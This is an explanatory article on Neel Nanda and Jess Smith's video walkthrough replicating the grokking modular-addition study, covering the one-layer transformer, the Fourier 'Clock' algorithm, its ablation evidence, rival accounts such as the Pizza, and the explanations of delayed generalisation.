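# Neel Nanda's walkthrough replicating the grokking modular-addition circuit

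## What is the walkthrough, and what does its first part build?

*A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* is a three-part video tutorial with accompanying code, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published on 12 March 2023. Nanda and Jess Smith replicate part of their own research in it, writing the code together and discussing each step. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of a small neural network trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, and worked out how it does the sum. They used this to explain why the network fits its training examples early, fails on all other examples for thousands of steps, and then rather suddenly gets those right too, a pattern researchers call grokking.

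Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and internal activations to learn how it computes its outputs. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, though Nanda admits the term is fuzzy.

The three videos follow the order of the research. Part 1 trains the network and confirms that it groks, part 2 reverse-engineers the trained network, and part 3 returns to the training run to examine how the circuit formed. In *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, the blog post announcing the series, Nanda called it an experiment with a new format and asked viewers how useful they found it.

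### The post, the paper, the videos and the demo

Four works cover this ground and are easy to confuse. Nanda did the original research during time off after leaving the AI company Anthropic. In August 2022, Nanda published a long post about it, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked forums for AI safety research. In *Interlude*, a short notice on the blog, Nanda directed readers to that post and to a Colab notebook, a document of runnable code that opens in a browser.

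By January 2023 the post had become the paper, which has five authors and which the machine learning conference ICLR accepted as a spotlight. The paper has its own annotated notebook, with saved copies of the network to download. Tom Lieberum had built the minimal set-up, Nanda had reverse-engineered the network, and Smith had run the experiments with other random seeds, architectures and settings. Those experiments were good preparation for a video about training such a network from scratch.

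The walkthrough came two months later. Its YouTube page links separately to the code and to TransformerLens, Nanda's open-source library for inspecting and changing the internal activations of transformers. TransformerLens includes a grokking demo, a notebook that trains a network on modular addition, checks that it groks and does some analysis. In TransformerLens' *Tutorials*, the library's maintainers call this demo "light on explanation" and suggest pairing it with Nanda's video series on the paper, without naming the series. The walkthrough fits that description, but neither page identifies the demo as the walkthrough's code, so the two may be different.

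### Grokking before the walkthrough

Grokking looks strange only in comparison with how machine learning usually goes. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. A network can get a low loss by memorising, so practitioners keep some examples out of training as a test set. Balcells (2024) explains in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook written while learning the material, that performance on the test set usually roughly follows performance on the training set. If the training loss falls while the test loss stays high, the network has overfitted, and most people would stop the run and change something.

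Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that training can be stopped too early. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. They gave the network some entries of a table and tested it on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. They represented each number as an abstract symbol, with no information about its digits or order, so the network could learn how 5 relates to 4 only from the table entries.

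In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level. They chose the conditions for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. They allowed ten times their usual number of steps and left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights unless the training loss keeps them large. With weight decay, the networks needed far less data to generalise.

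The delay also depends on how much of the table the network trains on. On one permutation task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together, so there was little grokking.

Modular addition was among their tasks and has since become the standard one. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls it the fruit fly of grokking. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. In Balcells' example, 70 + 50 = 120, which leaves 7.

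### Part 1: the task and the data

The first video runs for just over half an hour. Its chapter list gives the order of the decisions, and the paper gives the values. After introducing grokking, Nanda and Smith define the task. Each input is "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112 and "=" is a special symbol marking the position where the network's answer is read. The network chooses among 113 possible answers, so this is a classification problem even though it involves arithmetic.

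The modulus is 113, which is prime. Nanda explained on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, the month before the walkthrough that a prime makes things a bit cleaner but is probably not necessary. The number is also small enough that all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs can be listed. The model is trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on all the rest, so the test accuracy covers every unseen sum and has no sampling error.

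One chapter of the video explains why the network trains on only 30% of the addition table. The paper's experiments with other fractions gave results similar to those of Power and colleagues. With enough of the table, training and test loss drop sharply together. With too little, the network may only ever memorise. Grokking happens between these extremes, and in the discussion under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* Nanda described the right amount of data as the amount at which training only marginally favours the general solution. The 30% was therefore chosen to produce grokking, and someone who simply wanted a network that adds modulo 113 would use more data.

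### The model

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, cut down to one layer. It processes an input in four steps.

1. The embedding is a lookup table. It turns each of the three symbols into a list of 128 numbers, to which the network adds a second list that marks the symbol's position.
2. The attention layer moves information between positions, and no other part of the network can. It has four heads. Each head computes how much weight the "=" position should give to each position, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the list at "=".
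3. The MLP layer has 512 simple units, or neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at "=" and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not, a rule called ReLU.
4. The unembedding converts what is now at "=" into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

In the paper's notation, with $t_i$ for the symbol at position $i$, $p_i$ for the position's own list, and positions counted from 0 so that "=" sits at position 2:

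$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E t_i + p_i, \qquad x^{(1)} = x_2^{(0)} + \text{output of the four heads},$$

$$\text{Logits} = W_U\left(x^{(1)} + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x^{(1)})\right).$$

Every $W$ is a table of learned weights. On these dimensions the whole network has roughly 227,000 of them.

The design also leaves out LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales the list of numbers at each position before the next part reads it. Lieberum found that grokking still happens without LayerNorm and with only one layer. Omitting LayerNorm simplifies the later analysis because, with no rescaling between the neurons and the logits, one can multiply $W_U$ by $W_{out}$ to get a single table showing how each neuron raises or lowers each answer's logit. On AXRP, Nanda also described the network as having no biases (constants added to a layer's output). More exactly, according to the paper's appendix,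 only the MLP layer has them.

### The optimiser and the loss

The loss is cross-entropy, computed only from the network's output at "=". It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, and a perfect one would have a loss of 0.

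Training uses AdamW, a common method that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. Many of the settings match those of the original grokking work.

| Setting | Power and colleagues, most runs | Nanda and colleagues, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Width | 128 | 128 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 4 |
| Share of table used for training | varied | 30% |
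| Examples per update | 512, or half the training set if smaller | the whole training set |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 1 | 1 |
| Updates | 100,000 | 40,000 |

The earlier paper gives reasons for some of these values. Power and colleagues found that the network generalised only if the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude. They also found that weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. A weight decay of 1 is very strong. With a learning rate of 0.001, it shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each update, so a weight that the training loss did not maintain would lose half its size in about 700 updates. Part 3 covers how weight decay relates to the delay.

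Training is full-batch, meaning each update uses all the training pairs. This is unusual, and the paper gives no reason for it. With so few examples, it takes little compute, and it removes one source of noise from the curves. It also means that an epoch, one pass through the training data, is a single update.

### The result

Nanda and colleagues trained the network from five random starting points, and it grokked each time. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, and after around 10,000 epochs test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent rerun with the same main settings, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017, about 74 times as many epochs.

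In the saved run that Balcells plots, training loss falls below one in a million in just over 1,000 epochs, while test loss stays where it was or gets slightly worse. Test loss begins to drop sharply shortly before epoch 10,000 and falls below one in a million at around epoch 14,000. Between the two drops, the network does worse on unseen pairs than an even guess would, which the loss curves show but accuracy hides. On AXRP, Nanda explains that guessing evenly is itself a skill, because the network would have to recognize that a pair is unfamiliar. It gets every training example right, so training never rewards it for being unsure, and it is confidently wrong on new pairs.

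Repeating part 1 takes little computing power. 575-lab's run took about 21 minutes on a single L4, a modest data-centre graphics processor, and would take roughly three hours on an ordinary CPU. The results may vary between runs, even with the same settings. An earlier 575-lab run with the same configuration, seed and data split ended at 99.84% test accuracy instead of 100% and learned a somewhat different internal solution. The developers attribute this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 updates.

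### Why so small?

Between the training run and the discussion of the results, Nanda and Smith spend about four minutes on model size and interpretability, then discuss what mechanistic interpretability is and the slingshot mechanism, a rival explanation of grokking. Nanda separately told AXRP that grokking was a mystery, but that it occurred in a tiny model, which ought to be possible to reverse-engineer. Doing so took a week and a half of staring at the weights before the method became clear, then another week or two of refining the account.

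The network is easier to study than a language model because it has few parts and its task is finite. One can run all 12,769 inputs through it and save every intermediate value. For the neurons, that comes to about 6.5 million numbers, which a laptop can easily handle. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so researchers must choose which examples to look at and hope they chose well.

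With a complete record, one can also arrange a single neuron's 12,769 outputs in a square, with a along one side and b along the other, to show its output for every possible input pair. Balcells calls this the most interesting conceptual leap of the exercise, and the hardest to absorb. In the trained network, the squares show regular, repeating patterns, as do the attention weights, whereas a network that stored answers one by one might show no clear pattern. Lieberum noticed this periodicity early in the project, and it was the first visible sign that the network had found a method.

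## How does the trained network add, and how can one tell?

The patterns repeat because the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, much as an hour hand that starts at 10 and moves forward 3 hours ends at 1. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and later papers call it the Clock. Their paper presents the analysis from part 2, with figures, for its main network.

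### Adding angles

The frequency k determines how the numbers are spaced round the circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting up from 0 to 113 goes round exactly k times and ends where it began, so the angle depends only on the remainder after division by 113, and the algorithm doesn't have to compute that remainder separately. The algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding turns a and b into the coordinates of their points on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
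2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the point for a + b:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights compare that point with the point for each candidate answer c. The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers in the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

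4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results, which gives the logit for c.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero, so every frequency gives its top score to the right answer. (The paper's text has a misprint in the first identity of step 2, with a in both cosines.)

In a small example modulo 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the answer is 1. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, which is the position of 1. Each candidate's score is the cosine of its angular distance from that position.

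| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right, but the closest wrong answers score 0.62 to the right answer's 1. Those wrong answers score low on a second frequency, which spaces the numbers differently, so adding it widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

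Modulo 113, the numbers are much closer together. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998. For k = 14, these are the answers 8 above and 8 below the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. At k = 35, the same two answers score −0.99. With a few frequencies, only the right answer scores well on all of them.

### Where the multiplication happens

Step 2 multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A weighted sum cannot do that, and a ReLU does not do it directly. An attention head can, because it scales what it reads from each position by an attention weight that itself depends on a and b. In the paper's network the "=" position pays almost no attention to itself, so each head divides its attention between a and b. If a's share is ½ + δ, and the head reads V_a and V_b from the two positions, its output is

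$$\tfrac12(V_a+V_b)+\delta\,(V_a-V_b).$$

Nanda and colleagues found that δ closely follows a difference of waves at one frequency, α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb). The fit explains at least about 98% of the variance in each head's attention. The second term of the output therefore contains products of waves in a and waves in b.

Only two of the four heads seem to work this way, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two have opposite values of δ and read nearly the same thing, so their products cancel. Together they pass on V_a + V_b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these heads make up for small embeddings, which weight decay encourages. For the other three frequencies, the MLP layer must do most of the multiplying. The paper does not explain how ReLU neurons do this, and much of the later dispute is about this step.

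### Finding the waves

The search starts with the repeating patterns in the 113 by 113 grids of attention weights and neuron outputs. For instance, the first head's attention repeats at k = 35 and the first neuron's output at k = 42.

A Fourier transform measures such patterns. Any list of 113 values is the sum of a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, and the transform gives the size of each. On a grid, the sum also includes products of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the values follow cos(w(a+b)), the cosine product and the sine product appear with equal size and opposite sign, by the first identity.

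Only six of the 56 frequencies have a non-negligible size in the embedding. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The key frequencies vary with the random starting point. Four other runs each ended up with three or four, mostly different ones.

Next come the output weights, the 113 by 512 table $W_L = W_U W_{out}$. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a reader's undated notes on the paper, explains how they reveal the key frequencies. One takes the Fourier transform down the list of answers, which yields two directions among the 512 neurons for each frequency, $u_k$ for the cosine and $v_k$ for the sine. Only the ten directions for the key frequencies have substantial size. The approximation

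$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^T + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^T,$$

where $\cos(w_k)$ and $\sin(w_k)$ are the lists of cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) over all answers c, leaves a residual under 0.55% of the table's norm. A table of this shape could have rank 113, and this one is close to rank 10.

The ten directions allow a more precise check. If the algorithm is right, the neurons' combined output along $u_k$ should be a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and their output along $v_k$ should be a multiple of $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Nanda and colleagues found that these multiples explain 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction. Along the cosine direction for $k = 14$, the coefficient of $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$ is 44.6 and that of $\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$ is −43.6.

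For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explain over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons in the k = 14 group affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency. Five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with one fitted coefficient, explain 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million logits.

### Testing by ablation

A good fit may still describe something the network does not use. Ablation tests this by changing part of the computation and measuring the loss.

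| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their one-frequency fits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

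Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing uniformly, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does not hurt performance. Part 3 of the walkthrough uses two ablations of this kind to track training.

These tests are strong evidence that the ten directions carry nearly everything the network needs. The loss falls when only the predicted terms remain, so the rest is on balance noise. The tests are much weaker evidence about how the network computes a + b. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* points out that a network that adds correctly must have some representation of the sum by the end. Finding that representation therefore does not show that the network used the identities in step 2 to produce it.

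### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that another route exists. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives a and b equal weight on every input. Constant attention cannot multiply, yet these networks also learned to add. Instead of adding angles, they take the midpoint of the two points:

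$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

and likewise for the sines. The midpoint lies along the line at half the angle of a + b, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b. The MLP layer then has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for that, and ReLUs can easily produce them. The score for c is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

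Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza. Its score is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. In the modulo 7 example with k = 1, the factor is 0.62 for 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3. When two points are almost opposite, their midpoint is near the centre, so its direction is hard to determine.

Zhong and colleagues also used the factor as a test. They measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in their example with constant attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. As they increased the role of learned attention, networks switched rather sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description neatly, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that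 met the team's strict standard for circles.

The Pizza makes the 95% figure less decisive because its formula overlaps with the Clock's. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, modulo 31, each formula explains 81% of the variance in logits made from the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with constant attention and found that the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. It traced this to a smaller wave in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which helps on the pairs where the Pizza is weak. A network can therefore produce Clock-like logits without multiplying in its attention layer.

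### What the MLP layer does

Yip and colleagues also explained how ReLU neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, a shift along the circle, and writes to the logits with phase 2φ. The phases are spread roughly evenly, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

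The neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under the curve. In the main network, their sum came within 3–5% of the integral. The pattern was common but not universal in other runs. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the same kind of cancellation as a vote. They studied simpler networks with no attention, which add modulo 23. Each neuron favours the right answer but adds errors that depend on its phase, and the errors cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. One flaw remains. If the neurons square their inputs, which makes the algebra easier, the total at each frequency is proportional to

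$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

So these networks also raise the scores of 2a and 2b, by half as much as they raise the score of the right answer. They use all 11 available frequencies, which makes the peak at the right answer sharp enough for it to score highest.

In one test, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU after training with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers, with the unchanged input or its cube. The network adds using the half of the ReLU that behaves like an absolute value. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

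### Two methods or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group centred on McGill University, argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are the same method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime like 113 has no such factors, but each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate.

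McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies make the right answer score above every wrong answer by a tenth of the right answer's score. That fits the three to five frequencies in the paper's runs. But the description is abstract enough to cover both methods, so it doesn't show whether the networks compute a + b in the same way.

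In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at what the neurons receive before the ReLU, including in the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to neurons of one frequency lay on a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance.

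This is probably too strong for the paper's own network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table modulo 59 with very weak weight decay. Two heads in the paper's network do seem to form products before the MLP layer. But for the other three frequencies, the MLP layer receives something close to V_a + V_b, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint.

In the abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also contrast their neurons, which are simple sums of waves, with the products that Nanda and colleagues fitted. The two findings are compatible because the sums describe the inputs to the ReLU and the products describe its outputs, and the ReLU itself creates products.

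The beginning of the paper's explanation (the circles at a few frequencies) and the end (the scores of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) and the sum that singles out the right answer) have therefore held up well for its own networks. The middle needs revision, because attention probably does only part of the multiplying, and the MLP layer does the rest by a process the paper did not describe. The explanation as a whole also does not extend to every network that learns modular addition.

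### Beyond addition

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use a more general version of the method for other group operations, such as composing permutations. Rotations are one way to represent numbers as matrices, and elements of other groups can also be represented as matrices, which a network could multiply. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on permutations under identical conditions used cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. This finding casts doubt on the general version for permutations.

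Multiplication modulo 113 fits better. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, used the paper's architecture and training settings and changed only the task. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 17 when divided by 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding seemed to use all frequencies about equally, as earlier researchers had reported. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had over 85% of their energy at a single frequency.

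The network thus appears to turn multiplication into addition and then add angles. Nguyen found the same structure in about 80% of random starts. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations like those in the paper, so it is less complete than the evidence for addition. The multiplication case also shows that the grid method is limited, because the stripes appear only if the analyst puts the numbers in the right order.

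## Why does the network start to generalise so late?

During the long wait before test loss falls, neither loss curve shows whether anything is changing inside the network. Training loss can't distinguish a network that has memorised its training answers from one that adds angles, because both fit the training pairs. In part 3, "Why does it grok?", Nanda and Smith define measures that can distinguish them, and apply these to the network at successive points in training. The definitions and figures are in the paper.

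### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues call these quantities progress measures, meaning that they change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and have a causal link to it. They adapted both from the ablations of part 2. To get the restricted loss of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), one does the following:

1. Run the network on all the pairs and arrange each candidate answer's logits in a 113 by 113 grid.
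2. Apply the Fourier transform to each grid, as in part 2.
3. Keep the constant and, for each key frequency, the four products of cos(wa) or sin(wa) with cos(wb) or sin(wb). Five key frequencies give 20 products. Set everything else to zero.
4. Reverse the transform and compute the loss from the new logits.

For the excluded loss, one deletes the key-frequency terms in step 3, keeps the rest, and computes the loss on the training pairs only. (For a similar ablation elsewhere in the paper, the count is 40 terms, probably because it includes waves in a alone and in b alone. Anyone coding this should check which version they are reproducing.)

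Memorised answers should follow no simple wave pattern, so they spread over thousands of terms, and deleting a few hardly affects them. A network that only memorises therefore keeps a low excluded loss, while one that relies on the circles has a high one. The training pairs suit this measurement because both methods work on them. Memorisation doesn't help on unseen pairs, so the excluded loss there would be high throughout and would not show the network moving from one method to the other.

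Both measures need the key frequencies, which are known only at the end of training, so one trains the network first and then goes back to the saved checkpoints. Balcells skips the training by downloading weights that others saved over a whole run. Nanda and colleagues also tried a variant that doesn't need to know the key frequencies. It computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the highest. The curves looked broadly similar. This variant still assumes that the network will end up using waves.

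### Three phases

In the paper's main run, the curves divide training into three phases. Fourier sparsity, in the last row, is a Gini coefficient that measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
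| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Fourier sparsity | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The main finding is in the middle column, where the ordinary losses stay flat for 8,000 epochs while the excluded loss climbs. This means the network gradually relies less on memory and more on the circles for its training answers. The general method is in place well before test loss falls, but it doesn't help on unseen pairs yet because the memorised part still adds confident wrong answers to the logits. Keeping only the key frequencies makes accuracy improve earlier than it does for the intact network. Test loss drops suddenly during cleanup, when the memorised part disappears.

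The circuit is only mostly in place when cleanup begins. It must still be getting stronger during cleanup, because the restricted loss keeps falling. The four other runs showed the same order of events. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied between them.

### What weight decay does

The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer from this that weight decay drives both phases. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. Memorising takes more weight with each pair added to the training set, while the general method needs the same amount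 for any number of pairs. With enough pairs, the general method gives the same training loss with smaller weights, and training gradually moves towards it.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that the network doesn't start with the more efficient method because each part of the circuit is of little use until the other parts exist. If so, the gradients towards the circuit are weak at first and strengthen together as the parts develop, which would also explain why the end is abrupt. They call their evidence for this only suggestive.

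Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed the argument into a theory with predictions. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In their theory, grokking requires a memorising circuit and a general circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn. They reproduced grokking under these conditions in a simulation with two hand-built lookup tables. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, generalisation was not delayed.

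Varma and colleagues then measured efficiency in one-layer transformers adding modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that used almost only the circles did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical training-set size, and from this they predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a small enough part of the table. They observed this, with a sharp threshold that didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. In semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples generalises late and only partly. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one of them ending at 83% test accuracy.

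These predictions are the best evidence for the efficiency account, though the theory implied only that semi-grokking was possible. Varma and colleagues assume that the network learns the general circuit slowly, and they list the cause among the open puzzles.

### Networks that grok without weight decay

The paper's own test was to remove weight decay. The network then never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently didn't form at all. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was an adequate substitute at two of the three strengths tried. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, was not. Nanda and colleagues also found that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower. (The epoch counts printed with this finding run the other way, 3,000 at a strength of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, so they are probably swapped.)

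In some other set-ups, networks grok without weight decay. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network without attention on 49% of the table modulo 97, using plain gradient descent and no regularisation. The network grokked, and its weight norms began to grow at the onset, whereas those in the paper the walkthrough replicates shrank. Adding regularisation made grokking faster and reduced the data needed. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the weight norm rose continuously.

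Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their account incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker effect in the same direction, which would explain why grokking slows as weight decay decreases but doesn't always disappear.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) give a more specific explanation, based on the loss function. They argue that the delay and the apparent need for weight decay both arise because cross-entropy, unlike the squared error Gromov used, doesn't penalise a logit for overshooting a target. Once a network gets every training pair right, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. In a network of L layers without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c to the power L, so the network can lower the loss just by growing its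 existing weights. Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer.

Without weight decay, the growth continues until it causes a rounding error. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's logit is about 16 ahead of the others, their contributions to the softmax sum are lost to rounding, so the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse and showed that generalisation stops when this collapse occurs.

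They tested the two parts of the argument separately, on networks without weight decay:

- To prevent the rounding error, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A network trained on 40% of the table modulo 113, which otherwise only memorised, now grokked, and its weights grew substantially as it did so.
- To prevent the growth of the logits, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. Networks then generalised without first overfitting. In one case, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113, test accuracy reached 100% within 400 iterations.

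On this account, weight decay works because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which they are growing. The delay lasts until further growth would increase the weight decay penalty more than it reduces the loss. This is strong evidence that logit growth causes much of the delay in networks trained with cross-entropy. It does less to explain why the rest of the gradient leads to a general method, where efficiency may still matter.

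The network's failure to grok without weight decay in the paper's test may therefore reflect floating-point arithmetic as well as any preference for small weights. Higher precision would not necessarily have helped, because Prieto and colleagues found that 64-bit precision only postpones the collapse, and with little data it still came before any progress on the test set.

### The slingshot mechanism

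Nearly six minutes of Part 1 cover another explanation. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on modular division without weight decay and saw a repeating cycle late in training. The norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and then the norm levelled off. Test accuracy tended to jump at the spikes, and without regularisation they found grokking almost exclusively in runs with spikes.

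The cycle appeared with Adam and similar optimisers, but not with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant, ε, which keeps tiny gradients from producing huge steps. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε enough, the slingshots and grokking both disappeared. With the largest value, the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates.

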